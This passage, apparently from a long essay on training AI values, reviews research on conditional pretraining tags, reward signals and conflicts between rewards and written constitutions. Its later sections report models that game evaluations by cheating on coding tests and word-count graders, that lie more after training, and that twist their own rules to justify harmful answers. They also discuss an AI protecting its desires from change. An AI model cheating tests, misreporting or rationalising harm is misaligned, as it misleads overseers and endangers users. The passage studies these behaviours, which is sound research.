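| "Nothing could have been done" (false) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.120 | 0.25 |
| Vague condolences | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.270 | 0.55 |
| Candid and kind | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.099 | 0.20 |

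The products add up to 0.489, which is P(good), and dividing each product by it gives the last column. With the good tag, the most likely answer is no longer the falsehood but the vague condolences. The candid answer has the highest score, but it scores only slightly above the condolences, which were three times as common to begin with. Conditioning on the good tag therefore tends to produce a typical acceptable answer, which may not be the best one.

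Because P(good | x) cannot exceed 1, the tag can make an answer at most 1/P(good) times as likely, or about twice as likely here, but it can make an answer that the scorer always rejects arbitrarily rare. A stricter label can make good answers more likely still. If the scorer called the three answers "excellent" with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.7, the candid answer's probability would rise to 0.77 after that tag. But only 9% of answers would carry the tag, so the model would have fewer examples to learn its meaning from.

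If the scorer assigned good tags at random, P(good | x) would equal P(good) for every answer x. P(x | good) would then equal P(x), so the tag would have no effect. A tag that the developer never paired with any text is no more useful, because the network has not learned to associate it with any particular answer. An unfamiliar token might still change the output a little, but nothing would make that change favour candour.

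The tag also cannot produce an answer that the model would never give without it, because if P(x) is zero, so is the right-hand side. Networks rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, and they can combine familiar ideas in new ways. But with the numbers above, the good tag would raise a one-in-a-billion chance to only about one in 500 million.

### Tags from the first day of training

Researchers had already used tags to control features such as style. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) applied them to pretraining in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They trained 124-million-parameter networks from random weights on 3.3 billion tokens. In one experiment, they used a classifier to estimate how toxic each sentence was, then put a good or bad tag before the sentence based on that estimate. Tagging individual sentences worked much better than tagging whole documents.

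The team then generated 4,096 texts using the good tag. The classifier gave them an average toxicity of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for texts from a network trained without tags. The same classifier labelled the training data and scored the generated texts, so the result measures how well the network learned the classifier's standard, which may differ from what people find offensive.

Filtering out low-scoring documents also worked well. But in two other experiments, on personal information and Python code style, it reduced the network's general ability more than any other method. Tagging let the network learn from the bad text without imitating it when generating text. The tagged networks roughly matched ordinary ones on language tests, but not on programming problems.

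Using feedback from the start of training worked better than adding it later. On a measure of how often the network revealed personal information, tagging throughout pretraining lowered the score to 0.0013. The best method reached 0.0018 when the team used feedback only in the second half of training, and 0.0023 when they used it only in the last tenth. However, the tags did not make the networks secure. The team had another model search for prompts that would provoke bad output, and the prompts were still getting more effective after ten rounds.

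These networks started from random weights, so the tags did guide systems that had no prior practice. But this worked only because the tags were attached to billions of tokens of human text. From that text, the networks learned both how to write insults and polite sentences and which tag went with each.

The scorers' ability to judge text came from outside the model being trained. The toxicity classifier was a pretrained language model with further training on toxic comments. For Python style, the scorer was an ordinary program that checked each line against a published guide. A scorer therefore need not have learned anything if someone can write its standard as a program, but nobody knows how to write one that detects whether text is misleading.

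### Learned and inherited meanings

The tags in this study were new tokens, so their meaning came entirely from the passages that followed them, and swapping their names would have made no difference. If the scorer wrongly scores dialect as abuse, the "good" tag comes to mean, in part, text that avoids dialect.

A pretrained model already has associations with ordinary words from human text. These associations may help the model even before it trains on tagged text. They can also interfere, as when GPT-4 mostly ignored the label definitions that Mohammadi and colleagues had swapped. A developer who wants to use "good" in a narrow technical sense might do better with an invented token.

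The position of a label matters too. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) uses the ordinary words "Safe" and "Unsafe" but places them after each segment of pretraining text. A small classifier chooses the label and names the type of danger, such as violence. The training text ends after an unsafe label, so that the model learns to stop there. A label before a passage teaches the model P(x | good), which lets a developer request good text, while a label after it teaches P(good | x), which the model can use to judge what it has just written.

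### Grades and critiques

A single good or bad tag gives very little information about what is good or bad in a passage. *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a study done at NVIDIA, tested more informative labels. A judge model rated each document for writing style, expertise, educational value, factual accuracy and efficiency, then gave it an overall score from 1 to 5 and a critique of one or two sentences. The team put either the critique or one of five grades, from "low" to "high", before the document. The grades were ordinary text, not new tokens.

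The team first trained a network with 7.5 billion parameters from random weights, grading only the mathematics and code documents, which made up about a fifth of the training text. It averaged 48.7 on eight tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge, while a network trained on the same text without grades averaged 43.1. On grade-school mathematics, it scored 50.2 and the ungraded network scored 35.8.

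The team also continued training a model that had already had 95 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining. The table shows how the resulting model performed with different grades in its input.

| Grade at run time | Average of eight tests | Grade-school mathematics | Basic programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 30.9 | 52.1 |
| Low | 46.6 | 21.2 | 61.5 |
| Medium-low | 50.4 | 32.4 | 61.5 |
| Medium | 52.2 | 39.9 | 61.3 |
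| Medium-high | 53.1 | 41.2 | 59.9 |
| High | 51.7 | 43.9 | 59.4 |

When given no grade, the model scored 46.8, the same as a model trained without grades. We would expect this from Bayes' rule. If a model learns the correct probabilities for every grade, its probabilities without a grade are the average of these, weighted by how common each grade is, which is the distribution of the original text. The grades therefore improved performance only when someone supplied one at run time.

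Scores in the mathematics column rise with the grade, so the model had learned something about quality. In programming, "low" did as well as any other grade and much better than no grade. One likely reason is that only mathematics and code documents had grades, so even "low" indicated a technical document.

On an earlier version of the programming test, every grade lowered the score, and "high" cut it from 49.6 to 21.8. The test required a function called "find_Volume", for example, but the model wrote one called "calculate_triangular_prism_volume". With "high" in its input, the model chose a wrong name in 58% of its attempts, and almost all of these failed. The grade steered the model toward code like the graded examples, not toward the names the test required, though the longer names may well be better style. Cui and colleagues fixed the test by including the function's first line in the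 prompt.

The highest grade can also be too narrow. In a separate experiment on a large collection of code, only about 3.5% of documents earned the top grade, and many of these were formulaic. The resulting model solved 36.0% of problems on a harder programming test with the label "high" in its input and 44.8% with "medium-low". With "high", it also tended to import software libraries that the test environment did not have. In training on a mathematics collection, using only the top grade eventually led to declining performance, whereas performance kept improving when the training included lower grades with their labels.

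### How much of the meaning was already there

The gains could come from the wording of the prefixes rather than from training on them. A model might write better mathematics after the phrase "Flawless accuracy and deep expertise" because people use such phrases to introduce good work. Cui and colleagues checked this by giving the same prefixes to a model trained on the same documents without labels.

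| Training | Prefixes on offer at run time | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | Five grades, or none | 46.8 |
| No labels | Critiques, or none | 49.6 |
| Grades | Five grades | 53.1 |
| Critiques | Critiques | 55.7 |

Critiques raised the average score by 2.8 points even for the model that had trained without labels, and raised its competition mathematics score from 39.6 to 48.7. These gains seem to come from meaning the model had already learned. Training on critiques added another 6.1 points on average, so most of the average gain came from pairing critiques with documents during training. On competition mathematics, however, the model trained on critiques scored 46.5, slightly below the other model's 48.7.

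The advantage of critiques over grades is less certain than the averages suggest. The team tried 50 critiques but only five grades and picked the best using the tests themselves, so critiques had more chances to do well by luck. Results also varied widely by test. Critiques beat grades by 18 points on grade-school mathematics but lost by 5 on competition mathematics. Still, a critique plausibly teaches more than a grade, because it can distinguish an accurate but dull document from a lively but shallow one when both would earn a "medium".

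None of these tests concerns moral conduct. A clear, accurate and well-informed guide to deceiving investors could score highly on all five of the judge's criteria. The experiments show that labels can convey a fairly complex standard of quality, but not whether a critique such as "kind but misleading" would help a model answer the pet owner. The toxicity experiment comes closer to ethics, but avoiding insults is much easier than being honest with someone who is grieving.

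### Labels that change what a model absorbs

In conditional training, a label affects the model's output when someone supplies it at run time. Labels can also affect how much a model learns from a passage. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) showed this with tags that started out meaningless.

The team used facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced their names with random aliases. A definition might state that "xyz" is Cleopatra, and a separate training text might ask what xyz did and give the answer "Queen". Each definition began with one of two tags, both random six-character strings. In the first stage of training, definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the unreliable tag never did. If an unreliable definition stated that "abc" was Socrates,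 the answers about abc would describe somebody else. The team avoided the word "define" so that the pretrained 2.8-billion-parameter model could not rely on a meaning it already knew.

In the second stage, the model trained only on true definitions of new aliases, half carrying each tag. Afterwards, it answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it was larger when the team asked directly for the name behind an alias. Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, and it learned to predict both sets of definitions equally well. The first stage had changed how the model learned from new text, an effect the team calls implicit meta-learning.

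The effect depended on how well the tag predicted the truth. When each tag came with true definitions half the time, the model treated the tags alike, as Bayes' rule would suggest for tags that carry no information. When definitions with the reliable tag were true 95% of the time, the tag led the model to absorb the few false ones more than true definitions with the unreliable tag, even though the model had also trained on answers that contradicted the false ones.

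The second stage also included an equally large third group of definitions, with a new random tag absent from the first stage. When asked directly for the names, the model did better on aliases with the new tag than on those with the reliable tag, although one would expect it to trust the new tag less than the reliable one and more than the unreliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they do not know why. When they combined the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one. The first stage may have mostly taught the model to discount the unreliable tag and done little to build trust in the reliable one, but this would not explain why the model did better with an unknown tag than with one that had always been accurate.

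It is therefore unclear what the tags came to mean. Imran and colleagues interpret such results to mean that the model infers how reliable a source is from how well its statements fit other training data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider a similar idea, that the tags came to mean something like "this is true" and "this is false". They find this idea illuminating but doubt that it would have led anyone to predict the effect.

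They also offer a more mechanical explanation. After the first stage, training on a new definition with the reliable tag would change the model's weights in a direction more similar to the change from training on questions about the same alias. Learning the definition would then also improve the answers. The team found less alignment for the unreliable tag, but could not establish why.

To compare random strings with ordinary words, the team skipped the first stage and used "is" and "is not" as the tags. The model absorbed the "is" definitions better when asked directly for names, so the meaning of the words had some effect without practice. But the difference disappeared on questions about the person's life, such as which country they had lived in. Random strings had affected answers to such questions after the first stage of training, so practice with an arbitrary tag had a broader effect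 than a familiar word without practice.

The effect did not require human text. It also appeared, though only weakly, in a much smaller network trained from random weights on a toy problem. Aliases stood for numbers from 0 to 99, and each question asked whether an alias's number was in a list of eight. After training on about 77,000 questions, each seen 100 times, the network absorbed new definitions slightly more easily when they carried the reliable tag.

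## Reward signals and the behaviour they can reach

Unlike a label tag, a reward usually only scales the weight update that follows an answer, so it can act only on behaviour the model already produces at least occasionally.

### One number for a whole answer

Policy-gradient training samples an answer y to a prompt x and changes the weights θ by

Δθ = η · r · ∇ log π(y | x),

where π(y | x) is the model's probability of giving that answer, η is a small step size and r is the reward. The gradient, ∇ log π(y | x), is the direction in which a small change to the weights makes the answer more likely fastest. It depends on the answer and the network, and the reward only sets how far to move along it. If one scorer gives an answer 1 for being candid and another gives the same answer 1 for being polite, the two updates are identical.

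A popular method, group relative policy optimisation, has the model answer each prompt several times and replaces the raw reward with an advantage,

A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

Answers that score above the group's average become more likely, and the rest become less likely. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that every token in an answer gets the same advantage.

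Suppose a model answers the bereaved pet owner eight times, and the scorer gives 1 to the only candid answer and 0 to the others. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33, so the candid answer has an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others −0.38. If the candid answer also offers condolences, mentions hindsight and ends with a question, the update strengthens all of these along with the candour. The eight advantages add up to zero, so if every answer opens with the same words, the updates to those words cancel out. But if only the candid answer ends with a question, the model may learn to ask questions rather than to be candid. To separate the two habits, training needs other groups in which some candid answers end differently or some misleading ones end with a question.

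### When the good answer never turns up

If a model behaves in a certain way with probability p, the chance of seeing that behaviour at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With eight attempts per group, a behaviour with probability 0.1 appears in 57% of groups, and one with probability 0.001 appears in 0.8%. In the other 99.2%, every answer scores 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing. The same happens once a model has almost mastered the task, because eight candid answers with equal scores also have advantages of 0.

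Partial credit is one way round this. A scorer could give 0 to "nothing could have been done", 0.3 to vague condolences and 1 to a candid answer. The model would then still learn to prefer vagueness to falsehood from a group without any candid answers. Candour might be easier to reach from there, though the model could also keep giving vague answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Clay and colleagues in which rewards for intermediate progress worked where rewards for the final answer alone had failed.

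Practice on easier tasks can also help a model earn rewards on harder ones. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, give the example of a problem with five steps, each of which the model gets right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024, and only 2% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. But it gets single steps right often enough to train on them. Once practice has raised its accuracy on each step to 70%, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, and 77% of groups contain a success. The agent in *Read to Fight Monsters* needed a similar progression from simple games to the full one.

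Demonstrations avoid the sampling problem because the developer supplies the answer instead of waiting for the model to produce it. A few hundred demonstrations might raise a behaviour's probability from 0.001 to 0.1, making it frequent enough for reward to reinforce. Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment both fine-tune a model on good answers before reinforcement learning begins.

### Correct rewards and coin flips

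What a model has already learned also affects how much it gains from reward. Mao and colleagues tested this by starting reinforcement learning at 37 points in the training of OLMo-2 7B, whose developers had released saved copies. The model's pretraining covered 3,896 billion tokens, mostly from the web. A shorter stage, called mid-training, then used a curated mixture that included school-level mathematics problems.

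In each run, the team trained a copy for 500 updates on arithmetic word problems generated from templates, using four answers to one problem in each update, and then tested it on 200 other problems. In four runs per copy, correct answers earned 1 and wrong ones 0. In eight more runs, a coin flip decided each answer's reward, whether or not the answer was correct. The table shows accuracy before training, and the mean gain in percentage points and best final accuracy for each kind of reward.

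| Tokens of training so far | Accuracy before (%) | Mean gain, correct rewards | Best run, correct rewards (%) | Mean gain, random rewards | Best run, random rewards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 462 billion | 3.5 | 1.8 | 8.5 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| 839 billion | 3.5 | 27.6 | 55.0 | −0.5 | 4.0 |
| 3,896 billion (end of pretraining) | 2.5 | 79.5 | 90.5 | 4.3 | 13.0 |
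| 5 billion into mid-training | 13.5 | 85.9 | 100.0 | 26.8 | 77.5 |
| 50 billion into mid-training | 20.5 | 78.9 | 100.0 | −6.7 | 23.5 |

Early in pretraining, even correct rewards barely helped. Later, correct rewards worked very well, while random rewards still did little. In mid-training, random rewards sometimes produced large gains too.

The copies at 462 and 839 billion tokens both started at 3.5% accuracy, but the same correct rewards had very different effects on them. The earlier copy finished its four runs at 4.5%, 3.5%, 4.5% and 8.5%, and the later one at 55%, 33.5%, 16.5% and 19.5%. A model's score before training therefore does not show how much it could gain from reward. The sampling limit may explain the difference. The 3.5% counts only the answer each copy gives when the most likely token is chosen at every step. Training samples more varied answers, and the later copy may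 have produced correct ones more often.

The gains from random rewards were unreliable. Of the eight runs on the copy taken five billion tokens into mid-training, four reached between 59% and 77.5% accuracy, while the other four ended between 2.5% and 17.5%. Across the twelve mid-training copies, the mean change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded ten points for only three copies. Accuracy reached 50% at some scheduled test in 35 of the 96 runs, but only 15 runs ended at or above that level, because further random rewards undid the gains in the rest. The best runs show what accuracy a model can reach, but a developer would need correct answers to identify them, so the mean change is the better estimate of what random rewards will deliver.

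Some of the improvement was in how the models presented their answers. If a model solved a problem and then invented another, the scorer could pick a number from the invented one. When the team counted only the text before the next question, the copy from the end of pretraining scored 41.5% instead of 2.5%. Much of its apparent gain from correct rewards may therefore have come from learning to stop after answering. The two copies that scored 3.5% may also have differed in ability despite their equal scores.

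### The same coin flips for two learners

A better model writes better answers, so random rewards are more likely to land on a good one. To test whether this explains the difference between copies, Mao and colleagues took the last copy from pretraining and the first from mid-training, and trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the pretraining copy had written the answers, it gained 0.6 points on average and the mid-training copy gained 4.5. When the mid-training copy had written them, the pretraining copy gained 2.9 and the mid-training copy gained 13.7. Since both copies trained on the same data, the difference in their gains must come from the copies themselves.

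Each average covers only sixteen runs, and the runs varied widely. Of six statistical tests planned in advance, only one remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and it concerned the size of the change in either direction. So the evidence that the later copy changes more is stronger than the evidence that it improves more.

The prompt also affected the result. The team took the last copy from mid-training, which started at 20.5% accuracy, and replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens. In 32 runs, the prompt kept its instruction to solve the maths problem and show the reasoning, along with the markers for question and answer. In another 32, the whole prompt was random. The best run with the instruction and markers reached 68.5%, although the prompts contained no problem to solve. Accuracy in the fully random runs stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

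However, the runs with the instruction ended at an average of 17.5%, below their starting point, while those without it ended at 20.4%. The instruction made large changes possible in both directions. Four of the 32 runs with it gained more than ten points, but eight fell to 5% or less. The team also used slightly different methods to choose the two sets of random tokens, so the instruction may not account for the whole difference.

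Still, this result suggests how instructions and rewards can work together. Rewards assigned by coin flip could not direct the model to reason about arithmetic, but the instruction could prompt it to attempt something like it, and some of the updates happened to strengthen useful habits. The instruction could do this only because the model already associated "solve" and "reasoning" with a way of writing.

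### Memorised answers and details of the algorithm

Shao and colleagues had earlier found that random rewards improved the mathematics scores of Qwen2.5-Math, a model from Alibaba. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute most of this improvement to memorised test data. Given only part of a question from a well-known test, the model could often supply both the rest of the question and the answer. During training with misleading rewards, the answers to such questions became more predictable to the model, while the full text of question and answer became less predictable. The team could also raise or lower performance on the memorised questions by adjusting particular neurons.

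On a test that had not leaked into the training data, the model improved only slightly, and it improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. Yan and colleagues suggest that training brought out a tidier solution format and some ability the model already had.

Memorised answers are a less convincing explanation for OLMo-2's results. Yan and colleagues found no sign that the model had memorised the tests they examined, and Mao and colleagues generated their own problems. OLMo-2 had probably not seen the answers, but it had practised similar arithmetic problems during mid-training.

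Another proposed explanation for the gains from random rewards is clipping, a rule that removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion in one update. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, but one with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Shao and colleagues thought that this asymmetry might strengthen the model's existing tendencies. Chen and colleagues calculated the effect's maximum size and concluded that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal. They found that clipping makes a model's output less varied, which does not by itself make it more accurate. They also observed gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which suggests that contamination of Qwen's data is not the whole explanation.

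In Mao and colleagues' main experiments, only about 0.24% of updates involved any token outside the clipping limits, and an earlier set of 55 runs included large gains without any such updates. Clipping therefore seems unnecessary for the effect. *Exploration vs Exploitation* also cites a more sceptical study by Oertell and colleagues, who blame algorithmic heuristics and flaws in evaluation. The invented follow-up questions in OLMo-2's answers give some support to the criticism of evaluation.

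### New skills or sharper old ones

If rewards assigned at random can improve a model's arithmetic, the model must have had some of that ability before it received them. This doesn't show whether correct rewards can add new abilities, and earlier studies of problems that models failed and of repeated attempts left that question open.

Bangera and Gupta (2026) argue in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* that reward mostly makes existing skills more reliable. They examined thirteen copies of a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, saved at intervals while it trained with correct rewards. Its first-try accuracy on grade-school problems rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. With 256 tries per problem, it could already solve 94.5% of them at the start of this training and 96.9% by the end.

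Bangera and Gupta then planted arithmetic mistakes in correct solutions and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect them from the network's internal activity. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes for one type of mistake scored between 0.80 and 0.84 on all thirteen copies, with no clear trend. At the final answer, however, another probe distinguished early copies from late ones with a score of 0.93. They conclude that training changed the model's output more than its internal representation of a mistake.

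The evidence comes from one small model on one kind of problem, and the gain to be explained was only 3.3 points. The first copy was also taken 200 steps into training, so the comparison would miss any earlier internal change.

Wang and colleagues take the opposite view. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on single operations in four invented symbolic systems, one of them based on Rubik's Cube, then tested them on problems that required two to five operations in a row. Success rates on the longer problems correlated with the product of the success rates on the separate steps, at between 0.69 and 0.96. After training, models solved some problems that they had previously failed on every attempt, although the training included no problems of that length. The team also found that some skills got worse, because training for the highest average reward can weaken particular skills.

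As with the earlier studies, the two sides disagree partly about how many attempts to allow before calling a skill new. In the five-step example, the untrained model would probably fail all of a hundred attempts, but in a thousand it would succeed at least once about 91% of the time. Both sides can agree that the model needed some competence in each step before reward could improve its performance on the whole task.

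### From arithmetic to honesty

All of this evidence concerns mathematics and similar tasks with checkable answers, so it does not show that a model becomes ready to learn honesty, or any other value, in the same way.

Extending reward training to values assumes that someone can score them. A program can compare two numbers, but a scorer deciding whether an answer misleads a grieving person needs the same judgement that the training is meant to teach. If the scorer lacks that judgement, reward will train the model towards the scorer's mistakes. Anthropic had this problem when its preference model was poorly calibrated about the conduct of agents with tools.

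It would also assume that we can infer a model's readiness for one task from its readiness for another, which did not hold even within Mao and colleagues' experiments. At 462 billion tokens, correct rewards raised arithmetic accuracy to 8.5% at most, but they raised accuracy from 3% to over 97% on questions about where invented people live, with the relevant facts in the prompt. A model might likewise be ready to learn not to invent a citation long before it is ready to learn how to be candid with the pet owner.

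The idea of building up a skill from its parts may carry over better. To answer the owner well, a model has to know what could have been done, notice what the owner wants to believe, and find words that are both true and kind. If it manages each part fairly often but rarely all at once, practicing the parts should help. However, while correct steps guarantee a correct result in a multi-step calculation, an answer to the owner can be true and sound kind and still mislead by what it leaves out.

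Random rewards are the least likely to transfer, because they can only bring out habits the model already has, and a pretrained model has habits of both candour and comforting people with falsehoods. When Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded general helpfulness instead of traits such as truthfulness, the improvement disappeared, so what the reward measures matters a great deal for values.

### The same preferences, different principles

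Even if a scorer always picks the answer people would prefer, its choices may fit several principles, just as the pupil's exercises fitted more than one number series.

A small calculation shows why. Say a preference model scores answers by

s = a · (candour) + b · (length),

and in every training comparison the better answer is one unit more candid and one unit longer. To match a target gap of 2.2 in the score, training needs a + b = 2.2. It can satisfy this with a = 2.2 and b = 0, which values only candour, or with a = 0 and b = 2.2, which values only length. Both versions fit every comparison perfectly. Given a short, candid answer and a long, misleading one, they choose differently. More comparisons of the same kind would not help, however many thousands the developer collected, but even a few in which the short answer was the candid one would.

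Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, found a similar ambiguity in real preferences. They used language models to propose principles that would explain people's choices between chatbot answers. They then selected up to thirty principles and had a model use the list to predict choices it had not seen. On PRISM, a collection of conversations that often touch on social and ethical matters, the model predicted 65.7% of choices correctly with a list from DeepSeek v3.1 and 66.0% with one from GPT-4o-mini.

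The lists had little in common. DeepSeek's list favoured answers that express understanding of the user's concern, consider relationships and fully embody a character. GPT-4o-mini's list favoured answers that invite the user to say more, avoid repetition and give practical advice about cashflow. A developer's explanation of what people wanted would be quite different depending on which list they used.

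Clifford and colleagues picked this pair of lists because their scores were so close, so it illustrates the problem without showing how common it is. Both lists got about a third of the choices wrong, compared with half for guessing. They are mediocre explanations of the same data, and a much better one might be less ambiguous.

The wording of a principle did not fix its meaning either. When two different models both thought a principle applied, they agreed on which answer it favoured about 72% of the time. A single model agreed with itself on repeated runs about 81% of the time. The verdict also depended on how the principles were combined. A model that read the whole list reached the same verdict as a simple majority vote among the principles in only 73% of comparisons. This rose to 78% after the team filtered and rewrote the principles.

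Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions also often mix people's ultimate goals with the means they expect to achieve them. For example, a rater might prefer answers that tell the pet owner to call a vet because the rater believes a vet will give honest information. Because the reward does not distinguish the advice from the reason for it, a model could learn to value the referral for its own sake and recommend a vet who is known to tell owners whatever they want to hear.

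A written principle can help here, since "do not mislead the user" states which feature the developer had in mind. But the model has to connect those words with the right feature, and the rewards have to reinforce that connection rather than a different one.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

A model could also learn to want the reward itself rather than some feature of the answer, which would be more worrying. Alex Turner argues against treating this as the default in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Rewarding an agent for picking up rubbish strengthens the computations that led it to do so, such as those for recognising rubbish, looking for it and putting it away. In Turner's phrase, "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". The agent need not end up valuing the reward, or treating it as a measure of how good the world is.

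This fits the policy-gradient formula, in which the reward is only a multiplier. It also means a developer cannot learn a model's values by reading its reward function. Rewarding candid answers might strengthen concern for the pet owner, a tendency to use phrases about hindsight, or a habit of guessing what graders like. The result depends on what produced the rewarded answers, and therefore on what the model was like before the training.

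*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* argues that reward signals are a reason for worry. It concerns "brain-like AGI", which nobody has built yet. In such a system, one learning process improves the system's knowledge of the world, and another keeps adjusting its desires to predict reward. The longer the second process runs, the more closely the desires match the reward function, including its errors. If human approval is part of the reward, the system may learn that it can get approval by force.

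Developers could stop adjusting the desires at some point, but according to the essay, that would create two other problems: the system's values would depend on the order in which it happened to learn things, and it would have to extend them to situations unlike any in its training. People face a mild version of the first problem. Someone who avoids cigarettes for fear of addiction is protecting their present desires from a reward that would change them, and an AI system could do the same whether its present desires were good or bad.

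The two arguments are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. Turner's is about what reward does to an agent trained by policy gradients, and the essay's is about where a different kind of learner ends up if training continues. The sampling limit connects them for language models, because policy-gradient training cannot reinforce a way of cheating the scorer that the model never tries. But if the model has a one-in-a-million chance of trying it on each attempt, a training run with ten million attempts will contain about ten examples, and each success makes that way of cheating a little more likely. A more capable model will also think of more ways to cheat, so the sampling limit gives less protection as the model improves.

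## When rewards contradict the written principles

Reward can reinforce only what a model tries, but text the model has trained on can change what it tries. Berglund and colleagues showed this in a further experiment with their fictitious chatbots. They trained copies of LLaMA-7B, a small open model, on the chatbot descriptions. Control copies trained on the same material without any description of Pangolin, the chatbot that answers in German. All the copies then went through reinforcement learning on a prompt that had Pangolin review a film. The prompt was in English and did not mention German. The reward for an answer y was

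R(y) = sentiment(y) + 10 · german(y),

where sentiment(y) measures how positive the review is, from 0 to 1, and german(y) is 1 if the answer is in German and 0 otherwise.

The control copies wrote increasingly positive reviews in English, and their reward levelled off at about 0.95. They never found the larger reward for German because nothing in their training had led them to try it. After 500 training steps, the copies trained on descriptions of Pangolin were answering in German 88% of the time, and their reward reached 9.16. German alone accounts for about 8.8 of this, which leaves less than 0.4 for sentiment. Either their reviews were less positive than the control copies', or the scorer rated German sentiment inaccurately.

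Afterwards, these copies tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot. The descriptions had linked German only to Pangolin and had guided the copies' search for reward, but training on the reward then overrode them. Answering in German only as Pangolin and always answering in German fitted the reward equally well, so no update favoured the narrower rule. This was a toy experiment, and the descriptions and the reward agreed about Pangolin. The conflict is more direct when the reward favours what the text forbids.

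### A trained habit against a rule in the prompt

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) set up a conflict between rewards and written principles in five experiments with Llama 3 8B. In each, they had the model reason before answering and rewarded one habit: complying with harmful requests, or preferring risky options, safe options, immediate payoffs or delayed ones. They then tested the model with a constitution in its prompt that required the opposite.

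The longer the model had trained on the rewards, the less it followed the constitution and the more it twisted the constitution's principles in its reasoning. Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, a psychology term for arguing towards a conclusion one already favours by emphasising the reasons for it and downplaying those against. In one case, the model reasoned that a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry and so raise awareness of racism. This also happened outside harmful requests. Models trained to take risks found reasons to do so under a constitution that called for caution, and models trained to be cautious did the reverse.

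Another language model rated how motivated the reasoning was, on a scale from 1 to 5. One of the researchers independently rated 50 examples and came within a point of its score on 46. The prompt may have encouraged some of the behaviour, since it had the model state the answer it thought was correct before going through the constitution. When the prompt only instructed the model to follow the constitution, motivated reasoning usually still increased, though less smoothly.

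The contest was also uneven. The model had practised the habit in ten rounds of training, but it had never practised applying this constitution.

### When the model has practised both

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (November 2026) tested what happens when training has taught a model both the rules and the habit of breaking them. The team gave gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses and favour America. They trained the model first on documents about the rules, then on answers it had written with the constitution in its prompt, and finally with reinforcement learning, in which a judge scored how well its answers followed the constitution. This character training worked well by most measures. The trained model almost always chose the listed cheeses and American companies, which the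 original model rarely did.

The team then rewarded both the original and the character-trained models for answering harmful requests written in a particular style, and penalised them for answering the same requests written plainly. On new requests in the rewarded style, the original model's rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The character-trained models reached 60% in the same number of steps, and were about level with the original after 120. When the constitution judge kept scoring some of the other prompts throughout, the rate still reached 65%. A model whose constitution left out the rule against harm resisted about as well, so that rule does not explain why the character-trained models changed more slowly.

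Li and Liu's formula for the ideal result of reward training suggests why character training might delay a behaviour without preventing it. Character training makes harmful answers rarer at first, so reward training takes longer to sample enough of them. But the extra reward needed to make a harmful answer as likely as a refusal grows only with the logarithm of its initial rarity. With the drift penalty β at 0.1, an extra reward of 1 is enough for an answer that starts about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times rarer than a refusal. If the answer were ten times rarer still, the required extra reward would rise only to 1.23.

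The reasoning before the harmful answers differed much more than the rates did. At the end of training, 92% of the character-trained models' harmful answers followed reasoning that the models' rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model. In one case, a model dismissed a shiv as "just a small weapon". In others, models reasoned that card fraud was non-lethal or non-violent. The original model often treated a harmful request as an ordinary technical problem and offered no excuse.

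The character-trained models therefore still recalled the rule against harm, but wrongly concluded that it did not cover the case. A plausible explanation is that character training had taught them to consult their rules before answering. If a model then reached a rewarded answer by wrongly reasoning that a rule did not apply, training would strengthen that reasoning too.

The team tried putting the constitution back in the prompt and, separately, beginning the models' reasoning with a reminder of it, but neither brought the rate of harmful answers close to its original level. Kant's distinction between a missing rule and poor judgment applies here, because a reminder can restore a rule that a model has lost but may do little when the model misapplies a rule.

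The team also rewarded models in coding environments where they could score well by cheating. On one set of programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, the original model's rate of cheating rose from 3% to 38%, and the character-trained models also learned to cheat. Mixing in conversations that rewarded following the constitution, including its rule against gaming evaluations, made no difference to cheating on the coding tasks.

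The character training kept more of its effect on behaviour that the team had not rewarded. After the coding rewards, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original on short written tasks, such as a thank-you note that a grader scores by counting words like "grateful". After the rewards for harmful answers, the original model lied more on a test of honesty, while the character-trained models lied hardly more than before. But every model took harmful actions more often when tested as an agent, so the damage spread beyond the style of request used in the reward training.

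### Whether reasons protect a rule

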